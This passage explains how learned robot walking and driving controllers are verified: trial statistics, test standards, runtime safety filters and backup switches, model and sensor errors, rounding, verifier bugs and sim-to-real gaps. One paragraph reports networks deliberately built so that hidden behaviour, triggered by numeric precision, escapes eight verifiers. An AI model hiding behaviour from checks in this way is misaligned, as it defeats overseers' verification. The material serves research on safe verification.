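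No finite simulation can show that the pendulum never settles, and rounding errors might create a cycle that the equations don't have. Cyranka and colleagues therefore proved that the cycles exist. They wrote equations requiring each state to lead to the next and the last to lead back to the first. They then showed that a correction procedure, started close to the simulated cycle, must converge to an exact solution. The computer tracked every number as an interval wide enough to contain the rounding error. Each proven cycle is a counterexample to the liveness property that the pendulum eventually settles.

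The cycles are stable, so a system that starts near one can be drawn into it. Some appeared when the researchers changed the simulator's time step or its method of solving the equations of motion. A policy can therefore score well in the simulator it was trained in but misbehave in a slightly different one.

Controllers made of short formulas had more of these bad runs than deep networks did, even though short formulas are the easiest controllers to prove things about. They can still be a good choice, but a simple controller still needs a proof that it meets its specification.

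### A handful of trials on a real robot

Hardware experiments usually involve too few runs to give a strong bound on the failure rate. Borquez and colleagues' Go1 completed its course in all ten trials with each walking controller. By the formula, this shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate for one controller is at most 26%. With Gu's best policy, Digit crossed the slippery board in all five attempts, which gives a bound of 45%. A bound of 1% would require 299 runs without a failure.

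Comparing two policies is somewhat easier. The model-based controller never crossed the board. If it also had five attempts and the two were equally good, chance would give the learned policy all five successes in only one case out of 252. Another learned policy crossed 40% of the time. If that means two attempts out of five, a gap this large would arise by chance in one case out of 12, so the ranking of the two learned policies is much less certain.

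*Sequential tests* reduce the number of trials by letting experimenters check the results after each one. To show that a policy fails less than half the time, for example, they could start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.8 after each success and by 0.2 after each failure, and stop when it reaches 20. If the policy actually fails at least half the time, the expected score never rises from one trial to the next, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, however often the experimenters look. Six successes in a row bring the score to at least 20, as do eight successes with one failure. A test with the number of trials fixed in advance could reach the same confidence in five trials, but only if all five succeeded.

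These methods make good use of scarce trials, but they still need independent runs under conditions like those the robot will face in use, since fifty successes on the same patch of laboratory floor are little evidence that a robot can walk on wet grass.

### A test standard for legged robots

Laboratories use different floors, pushes and definitions of success, so even large sets of trials can be hard to compare. On 1 September 2026, China's state broadcaster reported the first international standard for testing legged robots (李, *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, 2026). According to the report, Chinese experts led the work, and the evaluation includes stairs, slopes and obstacles.

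ISO (2026) approved ISO 18646-5, a standard that describes ways to specify and evaluate how well a legged robot moves. According to its scope, it is "not intended for the verification or validation of safety requirements". ISO's summary of the final draft also leaves it to others to decide which aspects of performance to test for a given type of robot. Good results in these tests show what a robot can do under controlled conditions, but the standard doesn't use them to bound how often the robot falls elsewhere.

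Organisers and certifiers had already begun to use the tests before publication. *为全球机器人产业贡献“中国方案”* (经济日报, 2026), an article in China's Economic Daily, reports that the World Humanoid Robot Games adopted the methods for scoring and that a Chinese robot certification scheme uses some of the measures. In the article, the head of the ISO group behind the standard says that companies' measurements previously didn't match. In the United States, the standards body ASTM International has proposed a test, WK86916, of how legged robots cope with disturbances (*ASTM International Proposes Test Method for Legged Robots*, Robotics 247). This is closer to what a specification for balance needs.

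China has also issued six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (北京日报, 2026), an article in the Beijing Daily, lists some of their thresholds. A humanoid should be able to walk stably at 1 m/s or more on flat ground without a load, and should grasp rigid objects with one arm at least 90% of the time. To show a success rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, a company would need 29 successful grasps in a row, or 46 attempts with one failure. One of the standards covers a shared simulation platform, so that different companies can run the same scenarios.

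## Can a safeguard at run time make up for an unproved policy?

Nobody has yet proved a full-body walking policy safe, and trials bound its failure rate only under the conditions the tester sampled. Engineers can instead put a small component, called a *safety filter*, between the policy and the motors, so that only the filter needs a proof. The filter checks each command while the robot runs and replaces any that would lead to danger.

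The toy loop with next x = x + u and a limit of 1 on the lean shows how this works. Suppose the lean is 0.8 and the policy proposes u = +0.4, which would make the next lean 1.2. Any command between −1.8 and +0.2 keeps the lean within its limit, so the filter sends +0.2, the permitted command closest to the proposed one, and the next lean is exactly 1. At every lean between −1 and 1, u = 0 is permitted, so the filter always has a command to send and the lean never passes its limit, whatever the policy proposes. This proof doesn't depend on the policy, so it still holds after retraining and would be no harder for a network a thousand times larger.

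The filter needs a correct model, an accurate measurement of the lean, and at least one permitted command in every state it allows. The last is easy to guarantee here because the body stays still when the motor does nothing.

### Switching to a backup controller

The *simplex architecture* pairs the unproved policy with a simpler backup controller that engineers can verify. In advance, they find a set of safe states that the robot never leaves while the backup is in control. At each step, a switch predicts the state that the policy's command would lead to. If that state is in the set, the switch lets the command through. Otherwise it uses the backup's command, so the robot stays in the set either way.

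In the harder toy loop, the next lean is 1.2x + u, where x is the current lean and u is between −0.1 and 0.1. The policy u = −0.7x, clipped to those limits, can serve as the backup, since its Lyapunov function proves that a lean of at most 0.49 stays below 0.49. Suppose the lean is 0.48 and an unproved policy proposes u = 0. The next lean would be 0.576, which is above 0.49, so the switch sends the backup's −0.1 instead and the next lean is 0.476.

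A filter that checked only the limit of 1 would have let the proposed command through. If the policy went on doing nothing, that filter would first reject a command at a lean of 0.995, when even the strongest correction would take the lean to 1.09, past the limit. A filter therefore has to keep the robot in states from which it can recover.

The switch also has to act early enough. Some filters wait until the robot reaches the edge of the recoverable set, but the computer checks only at fixed intervals, so the robot may cross the edge between checks. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) found in simulation that such filters let the system run into obstacles, even with an exact model and perfect knowledge of the state. Triggering the filter one step earlier gave more collision-free runs and made the remaining collisions shallower.

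### Shields from temporal logic

A *shield* is a filter that engineers compute from a specification in temporal logic. Manganaris and colleagues explain that every formula in linear temporal logic has an equivalent automaton, a machine that has a finite number of states and changes state as the robot moves. A shield can therefore enforce rules that depend on the past, such as "after a push, do not speed up until the robot has taken two steady steps".

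To build a shield, engineers combine the automaton with a finite abstraction of the robot and solve the same kind of game that produced AMBER's controller. The shield keeps every winning command for each box, rather than the single one that synthesis needs, and lets the policy select among them. In the ten-box abstraction of the harder toy loop, the shield permits the commands −0.1, 0 and 0.1 in the box from 0 to 0.2. In the box from 0.2 to 0.4, it permits only −0.1, because even the command 0 could lead to a lean of 0.48, from which the game is lost.

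A shield needs a complete abstraction before the robot moves, so it suffers from the curse of dimensionality. Shields also enforce safety properties more easily than liveness properties, because no single command violates "eventually reach the charger". If the property includes a deadline, the shield can block commands that would make the robot miss it, but the abstraction must then also track time.

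### Changing the command or planning an escape

A *barrier-function filter* changes the policy's command as little as possible, whereas a simplex switch discards it entirely. If the policy proposed a command of 0 at a lean of 0.48, the filter would send −0.086, which leads to a lean of 0.49, the edge of the proved set. *CBF-RL* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the command closest to the policy's that satisfies the barrier condition.

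Engineers often also limit how fast the margin can shrink. In the first toy loop, a body leaning at 0.8 has a margin of 0.2. If the margin may at most halve at each step, the body must keep at least 0.1. The filter would then allow only +0.1 instead of +0.2, so the body slows down as it nears the limit. For the filter to work, engineers need a barrier function whose condition the motors can always satisfy, and a model of how each command changes that function's value.

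*Predictive filters* need a smaller safe set in advance but more computation while the robot runs. At each step, the filter looks for a sequence of commands that starts with the proposed one and brings the robot into a set already known to be safe. Suppose engineers have proved only that the body in the harder toy loop can stay within 0.1 of upright. From a lean of 0.4, the strongest corrections bring it into that range in eight steps, so a filter that plans ten steps ahead can allow a command leading to 0.4. From 0.48, the same recovery takes 17 steps, so the filter would reject a command leading to 0.48, although the body could still recover. *Shield-Loco* (2026) uses predictive filtering to protect learned walking policies.

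A *monitor* makes similar predictions but leaves the response to a person or another program. One example is the network that turned a humanoid's headlight red when it predicted a violation.

*Layered Safety* (2026) compared the two kinds of filter on a Go2 that had to avoid moving obstacles. The predictive filter failed because it updated too slowly. The barrier-function filter was fast enough, but it had only a very short look-ahead and its model left out the limits on what the robot could do. Combining them gave the highest success rate in every experiment, including one in which a yoga ball rolled towards a humanoid at 1.1 m/s.

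### Stopping a robot that has to balance

All of these safeguards need a safe state to put the robot in. An industrial arm has an obvious one, because its brakes lock the joints when the power is cut, but a walking robot would fall.

A robot that locks its joints can still fall quickly. In the pendulum model with a height of 0.9 m, a mass that starts at rest 2 cm beyond the edge of the foot is 27 cm beyond it one second later.

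Agility Robotics had this problem with its humanoid Digit. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, an early version had a safety controller outside the robot, and the robot would fall if it lost communication with that controller. The company then put a separate safety computer on board, which can step in when the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. It also added a *category 1 stop*. According to Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, this keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling.

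A robot must keep its balance during a controlled stop, even if somebody presses the stop button mid-stride or just after a push. To prove that the stop always works, engineers would need to compute the set of full-body states from which the backup controller can bring the robot to rest. Nobody has come close to doing this for a full-body model, with either grids or certificates. A filter therefore moves the hard part of the proof from the policy to the backup controller.

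Verifying a backup controller instead of the policy can still be worthwhile. The backup only has to stop the robot, so engineers can choose one that is easier to analyse than a policy that also has to run and climb stairs. But a filter with an unproved backup gives no guarantee, however simple the switch from policy to backup is.

### What legged robots use in place of a proved set

Researchers mostly approximate the recoverable set with a neural network, or use a simple model of the robot's path and leave balance to the walking controller.

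*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a learned version of the simplex architecture for the Go1. One policy makes the robot run towards a goal among obstacles, and a *recovery policy* takes over when the first is likely to fail. A third network predicts failure by estimating a *reach-avoid value*, which is negative if the first policy will reach the goal without a collision. The network's 19 inputs are the trunk's velocity and rotation, the position of the goal, and the distance to the nearest obstacle in 11 directions, and do not include joint angles.

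He and colleagues trained this network on 200,000 simulated runs of the fully trained running policy. When the predicted value rises above −0.05, a program searches the trunk velocities that the network predicts are safe for the one that would bring the robot closest to the goal. The recovery policy then tries to reach that velocity as fast as it can, and may drop the robot onto its knees to brake.

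Each controller went through 10,000 random simulated runs with each of three separately trained policies. Each run had eight obstacles in an area of 5.5 by 4 metres. A collision means contact on the trunk or legs, or a foot hitting something sideways, so many falls would also count as collisions.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
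| Running policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Running policy trained with less reward for speed | 83.2% | 15.5% | 1.3% | 2.04 m/s |
| Running policy with safeguard | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Policy trained under a safety constraint | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |
| Constrained policy with safeguard | 70.5% | 2.8% | 26.7% | 1.22 m/s |

The safeguard cut collisions by about three quarters. Reducing the reward for speed slowed the robot about as much but was much less effective, with 15.5% of runs still ending in a collision. The safeguard barely changed the success rate, however, because timeouts rose by almost as much as collisions fell. A robot that gets stuck between obstacles is safe but doesn't reach its goal, which for most uses is still better than a collision.

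The remaining collisions show the difference between a learned safe set and a proved one. Making the threshold stricter or looser changed the collision rate little, keeping it between 4.3% and 5.8%. The training labels mattered much more. They marked the last ten steps before a collision as increasingly dangerous, and when He and colleagues marked only the collision itself, the safeguarded policy collided in 14.7% of runs.

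On the physical robot, the full system succeeded in at least nine of ten runs at each of three sites. Its only collision in a dim corridor happened because the vision network missed an object. He and colleagues also warn that the system learned from static obstacles, so an object moving too fast for the recovery policy to react may hit the robot.

Later work applied filters to humanoids. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) calculates a barrier function from camera images about ten times a second and uses it to correct the walking commands of a Go2 and a G1. Without the filter, both robots would have headed straight for their goals regardless of obstacles. The G1 avoided a moving obstacle, but its barrier function briefly became negative. This cannot happen when the theory's conditions hold, so at least one condition must have failed on the robot. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid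 Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) trained a filter for the G1 that uses camera images and laser distance measurements. The version with both sensors had the fewest collisions and reached the goal most often.

These filters protect the robot from obstacles but assume that it can balance. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) includes balance in the safety condition, using all 36 state variables of a Go2 that must jump a 25 cm gap. The safety margin is the smallest of three margins, for trunk height, trunk tilt and the force of any contact other than at the feet. A trained adversary pushed the simulated robot with up to 30 newtons.

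A filter designed only to avoid failure rarely let the robot complete the jump, because staying on the near side is safe. A filter that also required the robot to reach the far side often got it across, but the robot could still fall on landing. A third filter required the robot to cross, land and remain safe afterwards. It succeeded significantly more often than the other two in 1,000 simulated runs per filter. Of these systems, this one is the closest to a filter against falling, and the evidence for it comes from trials.

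*CBF-RL* moves the filter into training. The filter corrects a humanoid's commands while the policy learns to climb stairs, and the reward also encourages safe commands. The finished policy runs without a filter, so the robot does not have to solve an optimisation problem at every step. But this gives up the filter's main advantage, because the robot's safety again depends on an unproved network.

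If no safeguard can prevent a fall, the robot can still try to fall in a way that does less damage. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) trained one policy to prevent falls, soften the impact of those that happen and get the robot up again. This protects the robot more than it protects a person standing next to it.

### Sitting down when a person approaches

Engineers can also design the robot so that a safe state is easier to reach. In September 2026 Agility Robotics announced a new version of its humanoid in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026). According to the announcement, quoted in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026), the robot looks out for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". The company's chief technology officer,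 Pras Velagapudi, says in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026) that the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects.

A robot resting low on the ground doesn't have to balance and can't fall far. Engineers therefore have to show that it can get down safely from every state in which a person might appear, and that it detects people in time, rather than prove that it can stay upright forever. If sitting down took two seconds and a person approached at 1.6 m/s, the robot would have to detect them at least 3.2 m away.

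Detection therefore becomes part of the safety argument. *Built for the Real World* says that the new robot will run its human detection on an onboard Nvidia computer. It also says that standards for AI in safety systems should require companies to measure how often their models fail and to monitor them after deployment. Agility's robots have so far worked behind physical barriers, but the company intends the new version to share a space with people, at a safe distance and without barriers. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that the new version will ship in 2027 and that a supervisor will also be able to stop it with a handheld device. These are a manufacturer's plans, and they don't show how often the robot will sit down in time.

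### Rules for robots that can fall over

Existing standards for industrial robots weren't written for machines that need power to stay upright. In proposing a new standard, BSI, the British standards body, notes that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes actively balanced robots, the standard for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites.

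The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots with what ISO calls "actively controlled stability". These robots, which may have legs or wheels, need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The standard applies only to workplaces where public access is restricted or forbidden, so it doesn't cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction a human operator controls entirely. A planned second part will cover integrating the robots into particular applications.

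In mid-2026, ISO 25785-1 was still a committee draft and had further rounds of comments and voting to go through. Agility and other companies in the industry are helping to write it. DIN, the German standards body, began a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a European and German standard.

The revision of ISO 13482 was further along, with a final draft awaiting approval. According to ISO, it will replace the 2014 edition and cover personal and commercial service robots, including the conditions under which they may touch people. It excludes industrial and medical robots, so the same humanoid could come under different standards in a warehouse and a hotel.

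European law will change before these standards are all in place. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that the EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The article summarises a guide that found that none of the five ISO texts it examined on humanoids and legged robots had been published. Under EU law, a machine built to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. No harmonised standard yet fully covers the safety of a walking humanoid, so manufacturers will have to provide more of the safety argument themselves, including what their robot does when it has to stop mid-step.

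## Why does a proof about the controller not guarantee what the robot does?

A proof about a learned controller is a theorem about three mathematical objects: a specification, a model of the robot and the function that the network computes. To conclude that the physical robot is safe, engineers need further assumptions, and the verifier checks none of them:

- The specification describes what people want from the robot.
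- The model's equations cover the way the robot's body moves.
- The sensors deliver the observations that the model predicts.
- The robot's computer calculates the same function that the verifier analysed.
- The verifier has no bug that affected the result.
- The motors, battery and joints still work as they did when engineers fitted the model.

If one of these assumptions is false, the theorem is still true but no longer guarantees that the robot will behave as intended. For instance, the specification is inadequate if a robot can satisfy every clause by standing still. The other assumptions can be false even if the specification is perfect.

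### Errors in the model

The proof for the first toy loop, next x = a·x + u, used a = 1 and the policy u = −0.5x. For any other a, the closed loop is next x = (a − 0.5)·x. The lean stays within its limit whenever a − 0.5 is between −1 and 1, so the policy is safe for any a between −0.5 and 1.5. But a robot with a = 1.6 follows next x = 1.1x, and its lean grows unless it starts exactly upright.

Pushes have a milder effect. With a = 1, pushes of up to 0.05 at each step left the lean within 0.1 of upright, and in general pushes of up to w leave it within 2w. The body may never return to upright, because a steady push of w holds it at a lean of 2w. If w is more than 0.5, the lean can exceed the limit of 1 and the safety proof fails.

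A *robust* proof includes such errors in the model and covers every value in a stated range, but the region it covers is usually smaller. The harder toy loop shows this. With pushes d included, it is next x = a·x + u + d, where u is limited to between −0.1 and 0.1. The policy is u = −0.7x, cut off at those limits. For a body to stay within a lean of r, the strongest correction must bring it back from r under the worst push, of size w, so a·r − 0.1 + w can be at most r. The largest such r is (0.1 − w)/(a − 1), using the largest a in the range.

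| Errors that the proof allows for | Largest lean covered |
|---|---|
| None (a = 1.2, no pushes) | 0.50 |
| a anywhere from 1.1 to 1.3, no pushes | 0.33 |
| a anywhere from 1.1 to 1.3, pushes up to 0.05 | 0.17 |
| a anywhere from 1.1 to 1.3, pushes up to 0.1 | None |

If a really is 1.2 and nobody pushes, the body recovers from a lean of 0.4, but none of the robust proofs covers that starting lean. A proof may cover too small a region to be useful if the engineer allows for large errors, but it may not apply to the robot if the engineer allows only for small ones.

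Allowing a range for a also helps only if the equation has the right form. Suppose a = 1 is correct in the first toy loop, but each command responds to the lean three steps earlier because the sensors and computer are slower than the model assumes. A body that has been leaning at 0.9 then moves to 0.45, 0, −0.45, −0.9 and −1.125, so it breaks the specification at the fifth step. At fifty steps a second, a three-step delay is only 0.06 seconds.

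### Verified race cars in a real hallway

The model also has to predict what the sensors report. If the toy policy receives x + e instead of x, where e is the sensor error, the first loop becomes next x = 0.5x − 0.5e. With errors of up to 0.1, the lean settles within 0.1 of upright. A sensor that sticks at zero does more harm, because the policy then makes no corrections.

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) tested how verified controllers perform when their sensors fail. The tests used a one-tenth-scale race car that had to drive along hallways with right-angled turns. A learned network steered the car using *LiDAR*, which measures the distance to the nearest surface along many laser rays. The throttle was constant, and the car reached about 2.4 m/s.

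The model had four variables for the car (two for position, plus speed and heading) and a formula for the distance along each ray. That distance depends on which wall the ray hits. When the car's position is uncertain, a ray might hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to check both cases. A full scan has 1,081 rays, far more than the tools of the time could handle, so most of the networks used only 21.

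Ivanov and colleagues trained 12 of these 21-ray networks, three for each combination of two training algorithms (DDPG and TD3) and two sizes (two layers of 64 or 128 units). The specification required the car to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one turn, from any start in a strip 20 cm wide. The researchers cut the strip into pieces 0.2 or 0.5 cm wide, and the verifier Verisig proved that ten of the 12 networks met the specification. Verifying a piece took between one and six and a half hours on average, depending on the network. They estimate that only about a tenth of this time was spent on the network and the rest on the equations for the car and its sensor.

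They also trained two networks with 41 rays and two with 61. Verisig verified one of the 41-ray networks, except for two of its 100 pieces, which were still unfinished after 24 hours. It verified neither of the 61-ray networks.

Each of the 12 networks with 21 rays then steered the physical car ten times with most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway left as it was.

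| Networks with 21 rays | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| 6 trained with TD3, all verified | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| 4 trained with DDPG, verified | 35 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| 2 trained with DDPG, not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The ten verified networks avoided the walls in 90 of 100 runs with the surfaces covered, but in only 64 of 100 in the unmodified hallway, where one network crashed in all ten of its runs. These counts are lenient, because a run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, while the proved property requires 0.3 m of clearance.

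The LiDAR caused the crashes. When a ray bounces off a reflective surface, the sensor reports that there is no obstacle in that direction. The formula in the proof was fairly accurate for the other rays, more than 90% of which came within 5 cm of its prediction. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five random rays near the turn. The network that had crashed in all ten real runs was then safe in 24% of simulated runs. Two networks that had been safe in nine of ten real runs were safe in 75% and 83%. Ivanov and colleagues tried to train a network to cope with missing rays but failed. Their training already included ordinary measurement noise, but a missing ray can change a measurement much more than that.

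They conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving when the environment resembles the model. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because with the surfaces covered, the two unverified networks were safe in 19 of 20 runs and the verified networks did no better. Failing to verify a network doesn't show that it is unsafe, and 20 runs are too few to reveal a small difference.

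Walking robots have similar trouble with their estimates of their own orientation, as the attacks by Shi and colleagues showed.

### Rounding

Most verifiers assume that a network computes with exact real numbers. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on two computers.

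Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that these differences can break a verified property. They trained two image classifiers and used the verifier MIPVerify to prove that no small change to an image's pixels would alter its classification. They adjusted the brightness of each image until the verifier could only just prove this, then searched for a small change that altered the classification anyway. They tried 64 images with five standard methods of calculating the output and found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, which is fast but the least accurate of the five methods, accounted for 32 of them.

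The search relied on proofs with almost no margin. CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, proved the property for 29 of the 32 original images but for none of the adjusted ones, so it produced no false proofs about them. But Jia and Rinard could also construct a network for which CROWN gave a wrong answer.

These experiments used image classifiers, where a tiny change in a score can switch the predicted class, whereas a joint target changes only slightly when the rounding changes. If rounding shifts the toy loop's next lean by at most 10⁻⁷, the body still settles within 2 × 10⁻⁷ of upright, by the same calculation as for pushes. But the proof has to include a bound on the rounding error, and that bound depends on how the robot's computer does the arithmetic.

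A malicious developer can make the effect much larger. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour changes completely with the precision or order of the calculation. One of them classified 98% of test images correctly when a graphics card processed ten at a time, but only 0.1% when the same card processed them one by one. Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers in ten configurations, and every configuration missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the four kinds of network tested.

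A verifier can provably be sound for exact arithmetic and unsound for the network that people actually run. A verifier for deployed networks will probably need strong assumptions about the computer, ideally a fixed precision and a fixed order of operations. Robot makers choose the onboard computer, so they can meet this condition more easily than the developer of an app that has to run on any phone. However, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that the usual exchange formats, such as ONNX, leave out the necessary implementation details. The few studies that address this problem verify a version of the network written as ordinary software, usually in C.

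Jia and Rinard suggest removing the problem by *quantising* the network, which restricts its weights and internal values to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough compared with the rounding error, rounding each result to the nearest multiple gives the exact value on every computer.

### Bugs in the verifier

Verifiers are large programs, and they can also be wrong about exact arithmetic. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests them on networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and it revealed bugs in leading verifiers. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools. The winner, Alpha-beta-CROWN, had one, and fourth-placed NeuralSAT had 94.

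The true number of errors may be higher, because the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. They count a claimed proof as wrong only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool with few recorded errors can therefore still be unsound. SobolBox had only two errors counted against it, although its developer says its proofs are unsound.

Rounding also complicates how competitions score verification tools. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that only came within a small tolerance of breaking the specification, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has to break the specification exactly, in one fixed version of the software, to overturn another tool's proof. A result very close to the boundary could still change in a different version of the software.

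If a verifier writes out its proof, a smaller program can check it, so users don't have to trust all of the verifier's code. Lean, for example, checks the proofs that Cao and colleagues obtained from a language model. Ladner and colleagues call having verifiers produce checkable proofs a longer-term goal for the competition.

### A battery that runs down

A robot also changes after engineers have fitted the model. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) compares a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, with its simulator. The robot's controller was model-based rather than learned. The specification limits how far the robot may overshoot a newly commanded speed in the first half second, then requires it to stay close to that speed for one second. Robustness is scored in metres per second.

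In simulation, the lowest expected score for any commanded speed was at least 0.014, a narrow pass. Akella and colleagues then searched for the commanded speed at which the robot and simulator differed most, choosing each new speed to test with a statistical model fitted to the results so far. They estimated the largest expected difference at 0.105 in the laboratory and 0.127 on a ramp of about 4°.

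Subtracting the difference from the simulated score gives a lower bound for the physical robot. In the laboratory, this bound is 0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091, so failure is possible but not certain. The robot did fail in a run at the highest forward speed, with a score of −0.045. Akella and colleagues think the draining battery was the likely reason, because the motors lost power until the robot could no longer reach its top speed. A proof that assumes a full battery could be correct and still stop applying as the battery drains during testing. On grass, sand and the ramp, the robot failed because it slipped.

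One remedy is a controller that adapts as the robot or the ground changes. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) recommends adaptation for two-legged robots but notes that it complicates verification. A policy that adapts by changing its weights needs a new proof after each change. If it adapts through its memory instead, the proof must cover a larger state that includes the memory.

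### Measuring the gap and adding it to the model

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames also used a measured gap in a verification procedure, in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022). They represented a four-legged robot by three numbers, two for its position and one for its heading. A navigation controller chose the forward and turning speeds ten times a second, and an existing walking controller turned these into leg movements. The procedure had four steps:

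1. Send the robot to a random place, give it a random command and record where it is 0.1 seconds later.
2. Measure how far this is from the simple model's prediction.
3. Repeat this 100 times and take the largest difference as the gap.
4. Add random disturbances up to the size of the gap to the model, and test the navigation controller in simulation.

By the formula for runs without a failure, 100 observations are enough to show with 95% confidence that the gap covers at least 97% of steps. The chosen controller reached its goal without a collision in at least 99% of simulated runs, also with 95% confidence. The physical robot then succeeded in all ten runs among randomly placed obstacles.

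Ten successes are encouraging but don't test the guarantee closely. The guarantee's 97% applies only to a single step of 0.1 seconds, while a simulated run could last 200 steps. If each step had an independent 3% chance of exceeding the gap, only about one run in 440 would stay within it for all 200 steps. Exceeding the gap may not cause a collision, but the calculation no longer rules one out. Covering all 200 steps with 99% probability by adding up the risks per step would require about 60,000 observations instead of 100.

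The observations also have to be independent draws from a fixed distribution, and the conditions the robot encounters in use have to follow that same distribution. Akella and colleagues moved the robot to a new random place before each observation to make the draws nearly independent. But a navigation controller doesn't choose commands at random, and a wet floor or a weak battery would change the distribution.

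The simulated disturbances are also random, but a real error can persist. In the first toy loop, random pushes spread evenly between −w and w typically leave the lean about 0.67w from upright, but a steady push of w holds it at 2w. A constant drift to the left resembles the steady push, so a robot whose controller passed the random tests can still hit a wall. The three numbers in the model describe only the robot's route, so the result doesn't prove that the robot keeps its balance.

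Later methods let the gap vary with the state and command, so that a proof doesn't have to assume the worst error everywhere. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a network to give the size of the gap and prove that it is valid even in states they didn't sample. They applied this to a pendulum and a wheeled robot. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) extends the idea to random effects, with a bound that holds across the whole state space with a stated probability. Both papers use data from a detailed simulator, where samples are easy to collect. Their bounds therefore cover the gap between a simple model and the detailed simulator, but not the gap between that simulator and the physical robot.

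*SPiDR* (2025) adds a penalty for uncertainty when training a policy. It proves that a policy that meets its safety limit in simulation with the penalty included also meets the limit in the real environment, provided the penalty is large enough to cover the difference between simulation and reality. Nobody knows that difference exactly. In experiments on real robots, the method did at least as well as ordinary training with randomised simulators.

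*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) gives a guarantee that holds however inaccurate the simulator is and covers an unlimited series of policy updates. Before a new policy is deployed, the method uses data collected in the real environment to calculate an upper bound on the policy's cost, and the policy has to pass a test based on this bound. A poor simulator only means that the method needs more real data. Because the bound is on average total cost, for a walking robot it would limit how often the robot falls but not prove that it never does.

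*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) argues that developers should make the reality gap part of a robot's safety argument, because a policy can keep succeeding at its task after a safety assumption stops being true. For example, most of the race car's networks steered well around most corners, so their driving did not reveal that the formula for the rays was wrong.

### Can anyone prove a physical system correct?

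Better measurements can make these assumptions more credible, but can't prove them. The philosopher James Fetzer made this point about ordinary software in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished a program as an abstract object from a program as a cause of a physical machine's behavior. We can prove things about an abstract program because its rules are true by definition, but rules about how a particular machine behaves are empirical claims that only observation can support. A conclusion that depends on those claims can't be more certain than they are, so Fetzer held that nobody can mathematically prove a running program correct.

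Ten computer scientists answered in an angry letter to *Communications of the ACM*, which had published the article. They said Fetzer had attacked a claim that people in the field didn't make, namely that verification gives an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware. The logician Jon Barwise saw the dispute as one about applied mathematics in general. Every use of mathematics on the physical world depends on how well a model fits, and engineers still calculate the loads on a bridge. Avra Cohn, who had worked on verifying the Viper microprocessor, accepted the limit and wrote that a proof could cover a description of a chip but not the chip itself.

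Fetzer was right about the logic, but his critics were right that proofs are still useful. A proof lets engineers test a short list of assumptions instead of worrying about infinitely many states in which the policy might go wrong. When a verified race car hit a wall, the proof had already ruled out a steering mistake within the model, so one of the assumptions had to be wrong.

The argument applies more strongly to robots than to the programs Fetzer wrote about. Engineers design computer chips to follow exact rules, and the chips nearly always do, whereas the grass or wet pavement under a robot was not designed to follow the equations in a proof about walking.

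Verification also has a logical limit. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any sound verification system has cases it can't settle, however long it runs, because they contain more information than the system can handle. Like the undecidability of hybrid automata, this limit doesn't rule out a proof for a particular robot.

### Guaranteed safe AI

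In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed using this kind of proof for AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes an approach with three parts:

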